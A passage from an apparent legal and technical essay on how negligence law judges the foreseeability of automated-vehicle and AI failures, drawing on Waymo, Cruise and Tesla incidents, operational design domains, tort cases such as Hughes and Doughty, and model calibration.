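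Investigators can reduce this bias by choosing the description and a cutoff date before they search, and by counting similar reports that were not followed by an accident. Documents from before the accident are the best evidence, because knowledge of the outcome cannot have influenced them. NHTSA's list of collision types predates the Williston crash, and NTSB's recommendations to Tesla predate the one in Delray Beach. Uber's rerun of the Tempe data is weaker evidence of foresight, because its engineers already knew how the crash had happened and might not have thought of the same changes earlier.

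Incomplete records may cause errors too, as hindsight does. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed regulators the next day, according to an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Cruise (2024) made public. Cruise tried to show the regulators a full video but did not point out the dragging, and poor internet connections probably kept some of them from seeing it clearly. An investigator who searches only official summaries could miss a precursor that was left out in a similar way.

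A rare failure may also have no precursor. In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), Cruise estimated that its fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. For a fleet that had driven 5 million miles, the chance of at least one such collision would be between

$$1-e^{-5/100} \approx 5\% \quad \text{and} \quad 1-e^{-5/10} \approx 39\%$$

A clean record over that distance would therefore not have shown that the fault was absent. Cruise made its estimate in about three weeks, from past driving data and simulations. This suggests it could have made a similar estimate before the accident if someone had thought to ask what the car would do after misreading a collision.

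### What crash rates add

Investigation reports cover crashes but not the millions of miles driven without one, so they are a poor guide to how often crashes happen. In Waymo's data for 170 million driverless miles, its cars were 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians, according to the Miami Herald's *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). If that means one-thirteenth as many crashes, the reduction is about 92 percent.

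Cruise's estimate implies that the fault would cause about 2 to 17 dangerous collisions over 170 million miles. That is few compared with the 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles that RAND gave for American drivers, but it is a lot for a single fault with a simple fix.

Waymo's figures do not apply to Autopilot, because a person shares the driving with it. Two deaths under trailers are not enough to calculate a crash rate for Autopilot, which would also require the distance Tesla drivers had covered with it on similar roads. The NTSB listed the lack of such exposure data as one of the safety issues in its Williston investigation.

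A low overall crash rate is a good reason to let a fleet keep operating, but a particular failure can still be foreseeable. Waymo's cars could be far safer than human drivers and still hit gates 16 times. An investigator would need the dates and details of the first 15 collisions to judge whether Waymo could have foreseen the last one.

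## Checking the conditions the system was designed for

Before releasing an automated driving system, a developer decides where and when it should work. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain (ODD). After an accident, a written ODD helps show which dangers the developer had considered and who was supposed to keep the car away from them.

The usual definition comes from *J3016* (2018), a vocabulary for automated driving published by the engineering association SAE International. A domain is the set of operating conditions in which a system "is specifically designed to function", including any limits on weather, place, time of day, traffic or type of road. For example, a vehicle may be designed to drive only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. A 2021 revision has the same definition.

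### How engineers describe a domain

ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), or ISO 34503, is an international standard for specifying domains. It sorts conditions into scenery (such as roads and junctions), the environment (such as weather and light) and dynamic elements (the traffic and the car itself). A hypothetical driverless taxi might have the following domain, with limits on rain and speed taken from the standard's examples.

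| Condition | Inside the domain | Outside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Road | Mapped city streets | Freeways, construction zones |
| Weather | Rain below 2.5 mm per hour | Heavier rain, snow |
| Traffic | Cars, cyclists, pedestrians | Police directing traffic by hand |
| Speed | Up to 70 km/h when dry, 40 km/h in rain | Anything faster |

Under ISO's rules, a general term without a stated limit covers every case, so if the developer writes only "rain", the domain includes cloudbursts. A listed zone likewise includes everything in it that the developer doesn't exclude, so a company that lists a city center has included its flooded streets. Companies can describe their domains in other ways, but a court could sensibly read those descriptions the same way, since the developer chose the words and could have added a limit.

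### Comparing the accident with the domain

Investigators need the domain that was in force on the day of the accident. A company can change it overnight by updating its software or maps, and a regulator can change it too. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit on November 11, 2026. The manual, the permit, the advertisements and the engineers' specification may also describe different domains. Investigators should collect all of them, because a user may have seen only the advertisements, and the car will keep to a limit only if engineers have programmed it in.

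Investigators can then use car logs, weather records and maps to establish what the conditions were, but the result may depend on how they measure them. If 2 millimeters of rain fell during the hour of the accident, the average rate over that hour was within the hypothetical taxi's limit of 2.5 millimeters per hour. But if all of that rain fell in ten minutes, the rate during those minutes was 12 millimeters per hour, nearly five times the limit. Developers can avoid this problem by adding a duration to the limit, as in ISO's example of a domain that allows up to two minutes of heavy rain.

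The driver or the system also has to notice when the car is about to leave its domain. SAE International's levels of automation specify who does this. At level 2, the system steers and controls the speed, but the driver watches the road and decides whether it is suitable for the system. At level 3, the driver need not watch the road, but the system must alert them to take over early enough for a typical person to respond. A level 4 system must reach a safe state by itself, for example by pulling over. A level 5 system has no domain limits and can drive wherever and whenever a person could.

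Investigators should also check whether the system enforced its limits. ISO recommends testing this by trying to switch the system on outside its domain and confirming that it stays off. If a car's map shows that the road is unsuitable and the system switches on anyway, the limit is documented but not enforced.

Operating outside the domain may not have contributed to the accident, and the same is true of a distribution shift. If a driverless taxi limited to daylight hits a cyclist just after sunset on a brightly lit street, it might have hit the same cyclist at noon.

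### Why the domain differs from the training distribution

People define a domain by describing it, but the training distribution depends on which examples the developer collected. An input can therefore be inside the domain but outside the training distribution, or the reverse.

| | Common in training | Rare or absent in training |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the domain | A car braking on a dry highway | A bathtub lying on the same highway in sunshine |
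| Outside the domain | A city street, for a feature limited to highways but trained on both | A snowy mountain pass, for a taxi trained and used only in a desert city |

The bathtub changes none of the listed conditions. The road, weather, light and speed are all within the limits, so the developer has in effect told people that the system can drive there. The developer therefore cannot blame the user for taking the system outside its domain, even if the training data contained no bathtubs. ISO acknowledges that in practice no domain definition will cover everything a car may encounter.

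The city street is the opposite case. The developer may have a lot of data about city streets and may have excluded them because the error rate there was too high. If a driver uses the feature on one and it fails, the developer foresaw both the type of failure and its rate. Its responsibility then depends on what it did to keep drivers from using the feature there.

A domain can also allow combinations of conditions that the training data lack. A domain that lists ten attributes with four permitted values each allows 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations. The data may contain plenty of fog, night driving and roundabouts, but no foggy roundabout at night. A broad domain is therefore poor evidence that the developer tested everything in it. Under guidance from the University of York, developers should demonstrate that a vehicle is safe within its defined conditions, and consider further restrictions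 if they cannot.

### When a limit makes the user responsible

A limit can fairly shift responsibility to a user who understands it and can respect it. A driver who has read "do not use in snow" and switches the system on in a snowstorm knowingly takes a risk. But a limit of 2.5 millimeters of rain per hour does not fairly shift responsibility to drivers, because they have no rain gauge to tell them when it is exceeded. Responsibility moves back to the maker if the maker could foresee that people would use the system outside its domain and could reasonably have blocked them.

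Two Teslas using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, crashed under trailers crossing the highway. The NTSB concluded that Tesla had not designed Autopilot for highways with cross traffic but let drivers use it on them. In 2017, the NTSB recommended restricting such systems to the conditions they were designed for because, without built-in safeguards, drivers could still misuse them.

Tesla argued that these limits do not apply to driver assistance, because the driver decides where to use it. Under SAE International's description of level 2, that decision does belong to the driver, so the argument has some force. But drivers may not decide properly, and a car with a map can check what kind of road it is on. General Motors launched Super Cruise in 2017 as a system that worked only on highways the company had mapped, so blocking use on other roads was feasible before the second Tesla crash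 in 2019. The NTSB listed Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot's use as a contributing factor in that crash, and the plaintiffs in *Benavides v. Tesla* later made a similar argument to a Florida jury about another crash.

A passenger in a driverless taxi is not responsible for checking whether conditions suit the car. In May 2026, during floods in Atlanta, a Waymo car carrying Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* (AJC), got stuck in water three times. AJC (2026) reports that a customer service agent had to reverse it out twice. Under one bridge, Knudsen saw that cars in the left lane were getting through more easily, but the taxi took the right lane. Even a clear statement of the conditions the car was designed for could not have made this her fault.

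### British and European rules

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides responsibility in a similar way. The government authorizes a self-driving feature for particular places and circumstances, and a company must ensure that the car continues to meet the legal test for driving itself. While the feature is driving, the person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives. If the car issues a "transition demand", that person has a set period to take over before the immunity ends. The Act also makes it an offense to market an unauthorized car in a way that could mislead people into thinking it can drive itself. In 2025, the government said it aimed to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027.

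The European Union's AI Act uses the more general terms "intended purpose" and "reasonably foreseeable misuse." A system's intended purpose is the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use. It depends on the provider's advertisements and sales statements as well as its instructions and technical documents, so a company that advertises a broader use cannot rely on a narrower purpose in the manual. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behavior or from interaction with other systems. The Act's rules for high-risk systems, which take effect in stages, require providers to assess the risks of both. Cars mostly fall under separate EU legislation.

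Suppose a company sells hospitals a model that predicts sepsis in adults, and doctors on an adult ward use it for a 15-year-old. The company could easily have foreseen this. It could put a warning in the instructions, and it could also have the software check the patient's date of birth, which would work even if nobody read the warning. The hospital has a duty to follow the instructions, so both may be at fault. The Act does not settle which of them pays damages. These terms are also harder to apply to general-purpose language models, because people use such models for almost anything.

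### Waymo's flooded roads

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded section of a road with a 40-mile-per-hour speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down but kept going. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the flood swept it into a creek. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles.

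This failure seems to have been foreseeable. The car had detected the danger, so the fault was at least partly in how it responded. The software could already flag a potentially impassable flood, so the engineers must have thought about floods. In 2018, SAE International had also listed flooded roads among the conditions in which even a level 5 system might have to pull over and wait.

It is less clear whether the flood was outside the car's domain. Waymo introduced "additional" restrictions later the same day, which suggests that it already had some, and an investigator would need to see the earlier ones. But the answer would make little difference to who was responsible, because the car had no driver to take over. If the flood was inside the domain, the car should have been able to handle it, and if it was outside, the car should have detected this and stopped safely.

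The new restrictions were an interim remedy that narrowed the domain. Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars off faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. Every affected car had the restrictions that day. In its letter of May 11, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that the final remedy was still under development and told Waymo to file an amended report describing it. A company can narrow a domain quickly because it does not have to retrain or redesign anything, so technical difficulty is seldom a good excuse for not doing it.

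The interim remedy soon fell short. On May 20, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour, AJC reports, and an empty Waymo car drove onto a flooded road and got stuck. Waymo said this happened before the National Weather Service had issued any flash flood alert. The restrictions kept cars out of conditions that tend to precede floods, so they depended on a warning arriving in time. A rule based only on official alerts would miss any flood that came before an alert. Waymo also uses other weather information, but no weather forecast would predict a flood from a broken water main. AJC asked how a car would respond to such a flood and got no answer.

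On Knudsen's ride the same day, the car first got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety and entered a flooded church parking lot. Pulling over is a standard response when a car leaves the conditions it was designed for, but here it took the car into floodwater. The parking lot was also outside the recall, which concerned faster roads.

Waymo closed its Atlanta service for a week. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several of the company's cars got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco on November 18. Five days later, Waymo suspended rides in the Bay Area before a forecast storm, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Stopping the whole service is a blunt precaution, but it does not depend on each car recognizing deep water.

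If someone had been hurt in San Antonio, the new restrictions would have been of limited use to them in court, because American federal courts generally do not admit a later safety measure as proof that the defendant was negligent or that the product was defective. But the restrictions came before the Atlanta floods, so if someone had been hurt there, they would help to show that Waymo already knew about the hazard.

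Waymo also narrowed its domain by restricting freeway driving after its cars drove through closed construction zones on freeways. NHTSA describes this restriction as the recall's interim remedy. Waymo later returned to freeways, and the California DMV banned it from the state's freeways after three of its cars entered a construction closure near Burlingame. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV cited "recurring incursions" despite earlier corrective actions. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that by the end of November, Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over closed freeway lanes and police hand signals. When a company widens a domain again, investigators should ask what evidence it had that the original problem was gone.

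### Can a maker define its way out of liability?

Manufacturers decide which conditions their own systems are designed for, and they could abuse this. ISO leaves the decision to the manufacturer's discretion, and SAE International bases a system's level of driving automation on what its manufacturer intended. A carmaker could exclude every difficult road, sell the car to people who will drive on those roads anyway, and blame each crash there on misuse. It could even limit the system to "conditions in which it works correctly", and then every failure would fall outside the conditions the system was designed for.

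The counterargument is that defining a narrow domain is honest and safe. A company that has never tested its cars in snow should say so and keep them out of it. If courts treated every stated limit as an attempt to evade responsibility, companies would have less reason to state limits precisely, and users would know less about what they were buying.

This reply is convincing when the maker enforces the limit. Enforcement costs money, as it did when Waymo gave up a week of fares in Atlanta, so a company has little reason to enforce limits it does not believe in. Stating a limit in a manual costs almost nothing, and the maker keeps the revenue from customers who ignore it. Limits also need to be objective, as ISO recommends. If the limit is only that the system must work correctly on a road, nobody can check in advance whether the road qualifies.

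A precise limit can also hurt a company in court. If it writes "do not use on roads with cross traffic", it can hardly argue afterward that a collision with cross traffic was unforeseeable. It may still win on the ground that it took reasonable precautions against a danger it had foreseen, if the warning was clear, the driver could have followed it and the company had no reasonable way to block the use.

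## Describing the harm at the level of generality that negligence law requires

Suppose a driverless car is traveling in clear weather on a highway it was designed for. It fails to brake for an overturned white truck lying across its lane, and its passenger is badly hurt. The developer says nobody could have foreseen that the software would miss this truck, at this angle, in the low morning sun. The passenger's lawyer says everyone in the industry knows that perception software makes mistakes. Both statements are true, so whether the accident was foreseeable depends on how one describes it.

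Long before machine learning, courts had to decide how generally to describe a harm. Under the general-type-of-harm rule, the type of harm must be foreseeable, but its extent and the exact way it happened need not be. The rule is hard to apply because courts must still decide which harms count as the same type.

### Oil, a lamp, a furnace and a boat

The modern rule comes from a case about a fire in Sydney Harbour. Oil from a ship had spread to a wharf where welders were working. According to Quimbee's case summary, *Overseas Tankship (U.K.) Ltd. v. Morts Dock & Engineering Co., Ltd*, the wharf's supervisor asked whether the oil could burn, was told it could not, and told the welders to carry on. A few days later, debris floating in the oil caught fire and the wharf burned. The trial judge found that the ship's operator could not reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water. The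 oil had also slightly damaged the wharf by getting onto it.

Under an older English rule, a careless person had to pay for every direct consequence, foreseeable or not. In *Wagon Mound (No. 1)* (1961), the Privy Council, a London court that then heard appeals from Australia, rejected that rule. The judgment requires damage "of such a kind as the reasonable man should have foreseen". The owners of the wharf could not recover for the fire merely because some damage from the oil was foreseeable. To support this, the judges imagined a careless act that does the same unforeseeable damage to two people and minor foreseeable damage to one of them. Under the old rule, only that person could recover for the unforeseeable damage, which would be hard to justify to the other.

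The House of Lords' decision in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963) shows how broad a "kind" of damage can be. One evening in 1958, Post Office workmen in Edinburgh went for tea and left an open manhole under a tent, with lighted paraffin lamps around it. Two boys, aged eight and ten, explored the tent. The younger one knocked a lamp into the hole, where paraffin vapor exploded and sent flames 30 feet into the air. He fell in and was severely burned.

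The Scottish courts rejected the claim because the experts agreed that nobody would have expected an explosion. According to *Remoteness of Damages*, a 1965 law review note, the Post Office's lawyers argued that a thirty-foot flame differed in kind from anything one might expect of a small lamp. All five judges in the House of Lords disagreed, because a child playing with a paraffin lamp may well burn himself, and an explosion is one way of getting burned. Lord Jenkins pointed out that on the Post Office's view, a boy could recover damages if he set his clothes alight with the lamp but not if it exploded in his face.

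Nine months later, the Court of Appeal reached the opposite result in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* (1963). Somebody in a factory knocked an asbestos-cement cover into a bath of molten cyanide at 800 degrees Celsius. Nobody thought this was dangerous, and two men went closer to look. A minute or two later, the liquid erupted and burned a worker who had come to deliver a message. Factories in England and the United States had used such covers for more than 20 years. Only experiments after the accident showed that, when heated above 500 degrees, the material produces water, which turns to steam and throws the liquid out.

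The worker argued that a splash was foreseeable and that the eruption was just a bigger splash. Lord Pearce, who had also sat in *Hughes*, called this "quite unrealistic", because the eruption came from a chemical change nobody knew about. This distinction is not very satisfying, because if an exploding lamp and a spilled lamp cause the same type of injury, it is hard to see why an eruption and a splash do not.

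Lord Justice Diplock gave a better reason for the different result. The Post Office had been careless about burns, because it should have had someone guard the manhole. The factory had not been careless about splashes, since a splash could reach only about a foot and the cover had slid in without splashing anyone. The factory could not have known that the cover would explode, so it would not have been at fault even if it had lowered the cover into the bath deliberately, and doing so by accident was no worse. The claim therefore failed because the factory had not breached its duty of care, however one describes the burns.

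In *Jolley v Sutton*, two courts described the same accident differently. The Law Gazette reports that a London council left a rotten boat beside a block of flats for more than two years. Two boys, aged 13 and 14, propped it up with a car jack to repair it, and it fell on one of them and paralyzed him. The council admitted negligence but denied that this accident was foreseeable, and the Court of Appeal agreed. *Regina v London Borough of Sutton, ex parte Jolley*, a summary of the court's 1998 decision, quotes Lord Woolf's view that nobody could reasonably have foreseen an accident to boys working under a propped-up boat, or anything similar.

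The House of Lords reversed this in 2000 and restored the trial judge's award, which Litigation Letter's *Children's Mischief is Foreseeable* puts at £621,710. The Lords described the risk as one that children would "meddle with the boat" and injure themselves, as quoted in *Jolley v Sutton*, a summary for law students. Another summary, *Jolley v Sutton London Borough Council*, adds that the council should have removed the boat whether or not it was dangerous, and that it saved nothing by leaving it there. Removing the boat would have protected a small child from falling through the planks and an older one from being crushed, which is a good reason to treat the two accidents as the same type.

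A shared precaution is not always enough, though. Section 29 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. In one of its examples, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. Not giving her the gun would have prevented the injury, but the reason not to give it to her was that she might shoot somebody, so the hunter is not liable for the broken toe. According to the section's comments, some harms can plausibly be described in more than one way, and the jury uses its common sense to choose between the descriptions.

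### Why the level of detail changes from duty to breach to scope

*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) describes how American courts use foreseeability to decide duty, breach and scope of liability. The judge decides duty as a question of law, and the answer guides later cases, so it makes sense to describe the risk broadly. Arizona, Wisconsin and a few other states have removed foreseeability from the duty decision, partly because they think juries should assess the facts. Most states have kept it, but most of their courts look at the particular injury or risk instead. A judge who finds the injury too unusual can therefore end the case before a jury hears it.

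The jury decides breach, which requires a description of the harm specific enough to show how likely it was, how bad it could be and what would have prevented it. The description must still cover everything the conduct put at risk. Abungu borrows an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends drive home equally drunk. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They were equally negligent because they exposed other people to the same dangers.

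To decide the scope of liability, courts compare what happened with those dangers, so the details of the injury matter more. A Connecticut court asked whether the injury was "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk". Abungu says that a claim can fail here because the harm came about through an unexpected chain of events. But even in the case cited for this, where a collision sent a locomotive around a circular track until it struck a railroad passenger in a second crash, the court held that the injury was foreseeable.

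### The overturned truck at three levels

The table applies three descriptions to the overturned truck. It assumes that the developer was careless in some way and that the accident would not have happened without that carelessness.

| Description | Foreseeable? | Claims that can succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Injury from a perception error | Always | Almost any, even if the carelessness concerned a different danger |
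| Collision with an unusual stationary object | Yes, for any developer of road vehicles | Those in which the developer omitted a reasonable precaution against such collisions |
| Collision with this truck in this light | Almost never | Those in which the developer already knew of a nearly identical failure |

The broadest description allows claims that should fail. Suppose the developer carelessly skipped tests with stationary obstacles that would have delayed the car's release by a month. During that month, a car mistakes a drifting plastic bag for something solid, brakes hard and injures its passenger's neck. If the developer had run the tests, the car would not yet have been on the road, and the injury did come from a perception error. But as with the child's toe, the injury did not come from the risk that made the conduct careless. Skipping the tests was careless because the car might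 hit something, and running them would not have changed how it reacted to the bag.

The boy in *Hughes* would have lost if the court had used the narrowest description of the harm. Any accident is unique if described in enough detail, and Lord Pearce warned in that case against demanding too much precision because "the facets of misadventure are innumerable". A description this narrow comes close to requiring instance foresight. A passenger could meet that requirement only with something like an engineer's email, written before the crash, about a car failing to detect an overturned white truck at sunrise.

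The middle description fits the decisions the developer had to make. Engineers can test the car with overturned vehicles and fallen loads. They can program it to brake for anything that fills the lane, whether or not the software can classify it. Neither precaution requires anyone to predict the color of the truck. If a reasonable developer would have taken one of them, and it would have prevented the crash, the passenger should win.

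The light may still belong in the description, because the details worth including are those that would have affected what a careful developer did. If the car stops for nearly every obstacle at noon in tests but misses many at sunrise, "a stationary object in low sun" is more useful than "a stationary object", because the developer could have tested at sunrise or kept its cars off eastbound highways for an hour.

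To compare its case with *Doughty*, a developer would have to show that the failure came from something its industry had no reason to suspect, such as a new paint that looks ordinary but absorbs the light from a car's laser sensor. It would also have to show that it took reasonable care against the dangers it did know about, or that such care would not have helped. Distribution shift alone does not meet the first requirement, because practitioners expect it.

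### Foreseeable harm without carelessness

Foreseeing the type of harm does not prove breach, because the claimant also has to show that the developer omitted a reasonable precaution.

Suppose a developer's car misses 5 of every 1,000 unusual obstacles in staged tests. The developer has already added a second sensor, and making the car more sensitive would cause it to brake for shadows and get hit from behind more often. The developer knows that the car will sometimes hit an overturned truck, and roughly how often. The developer may still have taken reasonable care, and if so, a claim based on the car's design will fail.

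A second developer leaves out the inexpensive extra sensor, and its car misses 30 in 1,000. The type of harm is as foreseeable as before, but this developer has probably been careless. If adding the sensor would have cut the misses from 30 to 5 without causing new ones, it would have prevented five out of six of these collisions, so a passenger can also show that the omission probably caused the crash.

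What lawyers call the value chain often includes several companies. One trains the perception model, another builds it into a car, and a third runs the taxis. They may foresee the same accident in different detail. The supplier of the model knows that it sometimes misses unusual objects, but the taxi company knows which highways its cars use and at what hours. They can also take different precautions. The supplier can measure and disclose error rates for different objects and lighting, the carmaker can add a sensor, and the taxi company can change its routes. If the supplier withheld the model's poor results at sunrise, it can't use the taxi company's ignorance of them as a defense, and that ignorance is evidence against the supplier.

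### Whether AI errors strain the rule

In a 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move so odd that one expert took it for a mistake. Selbst (2020) points out in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* that the program was nevertheless "still playing Go" and did nothing outside the game. Similarly, a diagnostic tool that fails will cause the harms of misdiagnosis, which are foreseeable as a category even if nobody can explain the particular error.

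Selbst contrasts this with a hypothetical from another law professor, Ryan Calo. A hybrid car learns that it is more efficient when it starts the day with a full battery, so it runs its engine in the garage overnight and kills the household with carbon monoxide. Selbst considers this unrealistic for a system built only to drive. Hitting an overturned truck is an ordinary driving accident, even if the software missed the truck for a strange reason.

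Selbst sees the problem in the breach element of negligence, and it concerns people who use AI rather than those who build it. Suppose a doctor relies on a system that finds patterns no human can see. The doctor often can't tell when the system is wrong, and if second-guessing it were easy, there would be little point in having it. If using the system was reasonable, then missing an error that no doctor could detect can't be unreasonable. A court would then have to hold the doctor liable for all such errors or for none. Selbst expects courts to choose none, which would leave injured patients without compensation even if the system makes fewer errors than doctors do.

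Making models easier to interpret would help with some of these errors. Selbst describes a model that learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die, probably because those patients noticed breathing problems sooner and got emergency treatment. Researchers found the pattern because they could inspect the model, and any doctor would recognize it as a bad reason to send someone home. But if the model had linked pneumonia to skin cancer, a doctor would not have known whether to believe the link.

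The argument is much weaker when the defendant is the developer. A doctor sees one answer about one patient, but the developer can test the system on thousands of past patients whose diagnoses are known and find out, for example, that it misses twice as many cases at hospitals with older scanners. The developer can do this without understanding any individual error. Selbst also treats the vision systems in cars as an exception, because a person can check whether there is a truck in the road.

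Selbst's confidence about categories of harm is less justified now, because it depended on each commercial AI system having a limited purpose, as was the case in 2020. Abungu discusses agents that plan and carry out many kinds of task with little supervision, and the kinds of harm they could cause are harder to list in advance.

Two other scholars, as Abungu summarizes their work, think it is enough for the general risk to have been foreseeable. In a proposal about scope of liability, Gabriel Weil would hold developers liable if they could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if the specific harm was unforeseeable. Maarten Herbosch argues that negligence law can still work if the category of harm was foreseeable to a reasonable developer or user, and that the law needs refinement rather than an overhaul.

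This approach goes little further than *Hughes* in the case of the overturned truck. It could make more difference when a system pursues a goal its developer did not intend, or when a criminal misuses it, which are the cases Weil thinks create the most uncertainty. But someone still has to define the general risk, and Abungu warns that different judges could reach opposite conclusions about the same accident.

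### Abungu's proposal to relax foreseeability at duty

Abungu would go further than Weil and Herbosch, for a reason that directly answers Matthias's claim that nobody can predict a learning machine. The argument has four steps:

1. AI systems are opaque and act independently because developers chose to build them that way. They could have used simpler models, but preferred accuracy, and they gave the system an objective instead of specifying each decision.
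2. A developer should not escape liability because of unpredictability that it created for its own benefit.
3. Courts should therefore make it easier for injured people to show foreseeability.
4. They should do so at duty, where a demand for too much detail can end a case before a jury considers whether the developer took care.

Abungu's proposal covers claims against developers for personal injuries caused by highly autonomous agents. Where courts already presume a duty, it would change little, except that policy arguments could defeat the duty only in extraordinary circumstances, such as a serious threat to national security. The main change would come in states such as New York, where Abungu says courts examine the particular facts. Courts there would instead treat any personal injury from an agent's misuse, malfunction or misalignment (behavior that conflicts with human intentions) as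 foreseeable when deciding whether the developer owed a duty.

In Abungu's example, an agent that schedules operations mistakenly gives a heart patient low priority, and the patient dies. The developer argues that nobody could have predicted how its planning software would interact with this hospital's data. Under a fact-specific approach, a judge might accept that argument and dismiss the claim. Under Abungu's approach, the court would go on to consider breach and scope, and the developer could still show that it had tested and monitored the agent properly.

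The first step is the weakest. Abungu concedes that simpler models are often less accurate, and for some tasks, such as recognizing pedestrians in photographs, they may not be good enough to use. In those cases, the choice may be whether to sell the product at all. Simple models can still fail under distribution shift, as DeGrave and colleagues found with their simpler X-ray models.

But the proposal about duty does not need that step. A company that releases an agent to schedule surgeries can foresee that a scheduling error might kill a patient, whether or not it could have built a more transparent agent. That seems reason enough to let a jury hear what precautions the company took. The change would probably matter little for driverless cars, since their makers ordinarily owe a duty of care already.

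### Whether a broad description turns negligence into strict liability

Critics fear that broad descriptions of harm would lead to strict liability, under which developers pay for harm regardless of how careful they were. If "injury from an AI error" is a type of harm, they reason, then every such injury is foreseeable. The legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating, whom Abungu cites, object in particular to removing foreseeability from duty. They argue that liability for unforeseeable harm is unlikely to make anyone more careful, since people cannot guard against what they cannot anticipate.

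The trial judge in *Doughty* had reasoned much as the critics fear. In the judge's view, everyone knew that some substances explode in a bath at 800 degrees, so the factory had to take "every possible precaution" against dropping in anything that might be one of them. Diplock objected that the furnace was there to have things put into it, so under this rule the factory could use it only at its own peril. One could say the same of a driverless car. Everyone knows that some inputs will make its software fail, but if the developer must keep the car away from all such inputs, the developer will be liable for every crash they cause.

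The trial judge's rule was strict, though, because it demanded every *possible* precaution. Describing the risk broadly does not make liability strict if the law still requires only reasonable care. In a similar reply to Esper and Keating, Abungu argues that courts that take foreseeability out of duty still consider it at breach and scope. Section 29 also limits liability to injuries that resulted from the risk that made the developer's conduct careless, so the passenger injured when the car braked for a plastic bag would lose.

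These replies depend on juries considering breach carefully. After a crash, a lawyer can nearly always name a test that the developer did not run, and hindsight makes that test look obvious. A developer's best protection is a record, made before the accident, of the conditions it considered, the tests it chose and its reasons for leaving others out. Describing the harm narrowly would also protect developers, whether or not they had been careful.

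Some people will still be injured by errors that no reasonable precaution would have prevented, and negligence law will not compensate them. In *Doughty*, Lord Justice Harman accepted that it might be desirable to make employers insure their workers against every accident, but he refused to stretch foreseeability to achieve it. A legislature that wants to compensate everyone injured by a driverless car can likewise require insurance or impose strict liability, without asking courts to call careful developers negligent.

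## Deciding whether uncertainty estimation was a reasonable precaution

A developer cannot know before release which image its car will misread, but the car's software may be able to flag that image when it arrives. An uncertainty estimate is a system's numerical estimate of how likely its output is to be wrong. When the number is high, the system can abstain by declining to answer or act, or by handing over to a person. This precaution does not require instance foresight, so an injured person's lawyer may argue that leaving it out was careless. The strength of that argument depends on how well the estimates work on unfamiliar inputs and how much harm or disruption false alarms cause.

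### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of 1,000 scans that it labels with 90 percent confidence, it should label about 900 correctly. To measure calibration, engineers put predictions with similar confidence into groups, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If group $s$ has $n_s$ of the $N$ predictions, the expected calibration error is

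$$\sum_s \frac{n_s}{N}\,|\text{accuracy}_s-\text{confidence}_s|$$

Suppose a model makes 600 predictions with 90 percent confidence and gets 90 percent of them right. It makes another 400 with 99 percent confidence and gets 89 percent right. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 percentage points. All of this seemingly small error comes from the 99 percent predictions, which a doctor would be least likely to check.

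A calibrated model can be useless. If 20 percent of patients are ill, a model that gives every patient a 20 percent chance of illness is perfectly calibrated but does not help a doctor decide whom to treat.

### Why networks can be confident far from their data

An image classifier computes a score $f_k$ for each possible answer $k$. The softmax formula then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

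$$p_k=\frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_r e^{f_r}}$$

The highest-scoring answer gets the highest probability, which developers often treat as the model's confidence. But this probability only reflects how the available answers compare with one another. A classifier of cats and dogs has to divide 100 percent between "cat" and "dog" even when the picture shows neither.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced images that looked meaningless to people but that leading networks assigned to familiar categories with 99.99 percent confidence. One looked like television static, and the network labeled it a lion. The researchers searched for such images deliberately, so the experiment does not show how often a camera would record one.

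*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) gave a mathematical explanation. In a ReLU network, a very common type, each unit passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. This divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the scores change linearly. Far enough out in any direction, the input stays in one region, so the gap between the top two scores keeps growing. With two possible answers, a gap of 2 gives a confidence of 88 percent. About ten times as far out, the gap is about 20 and the confidence is 99.9999998 percent, although the input is much less like anything in the training data.

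The theorem does not apply directly to photographs, because pixels have a minimum and maximum brightness. Hein and colleagues also found a partial remedy, which was to fill half of each training batch with noise images and train the network to give every answer the same probability on them. The network became less confident on noise and on unrelated photographs, and did about as well as before on its original task. Overconfidence therefore results partly from how developers train a network, and they have been able to reduce it since 2018.

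### How the main remedies work

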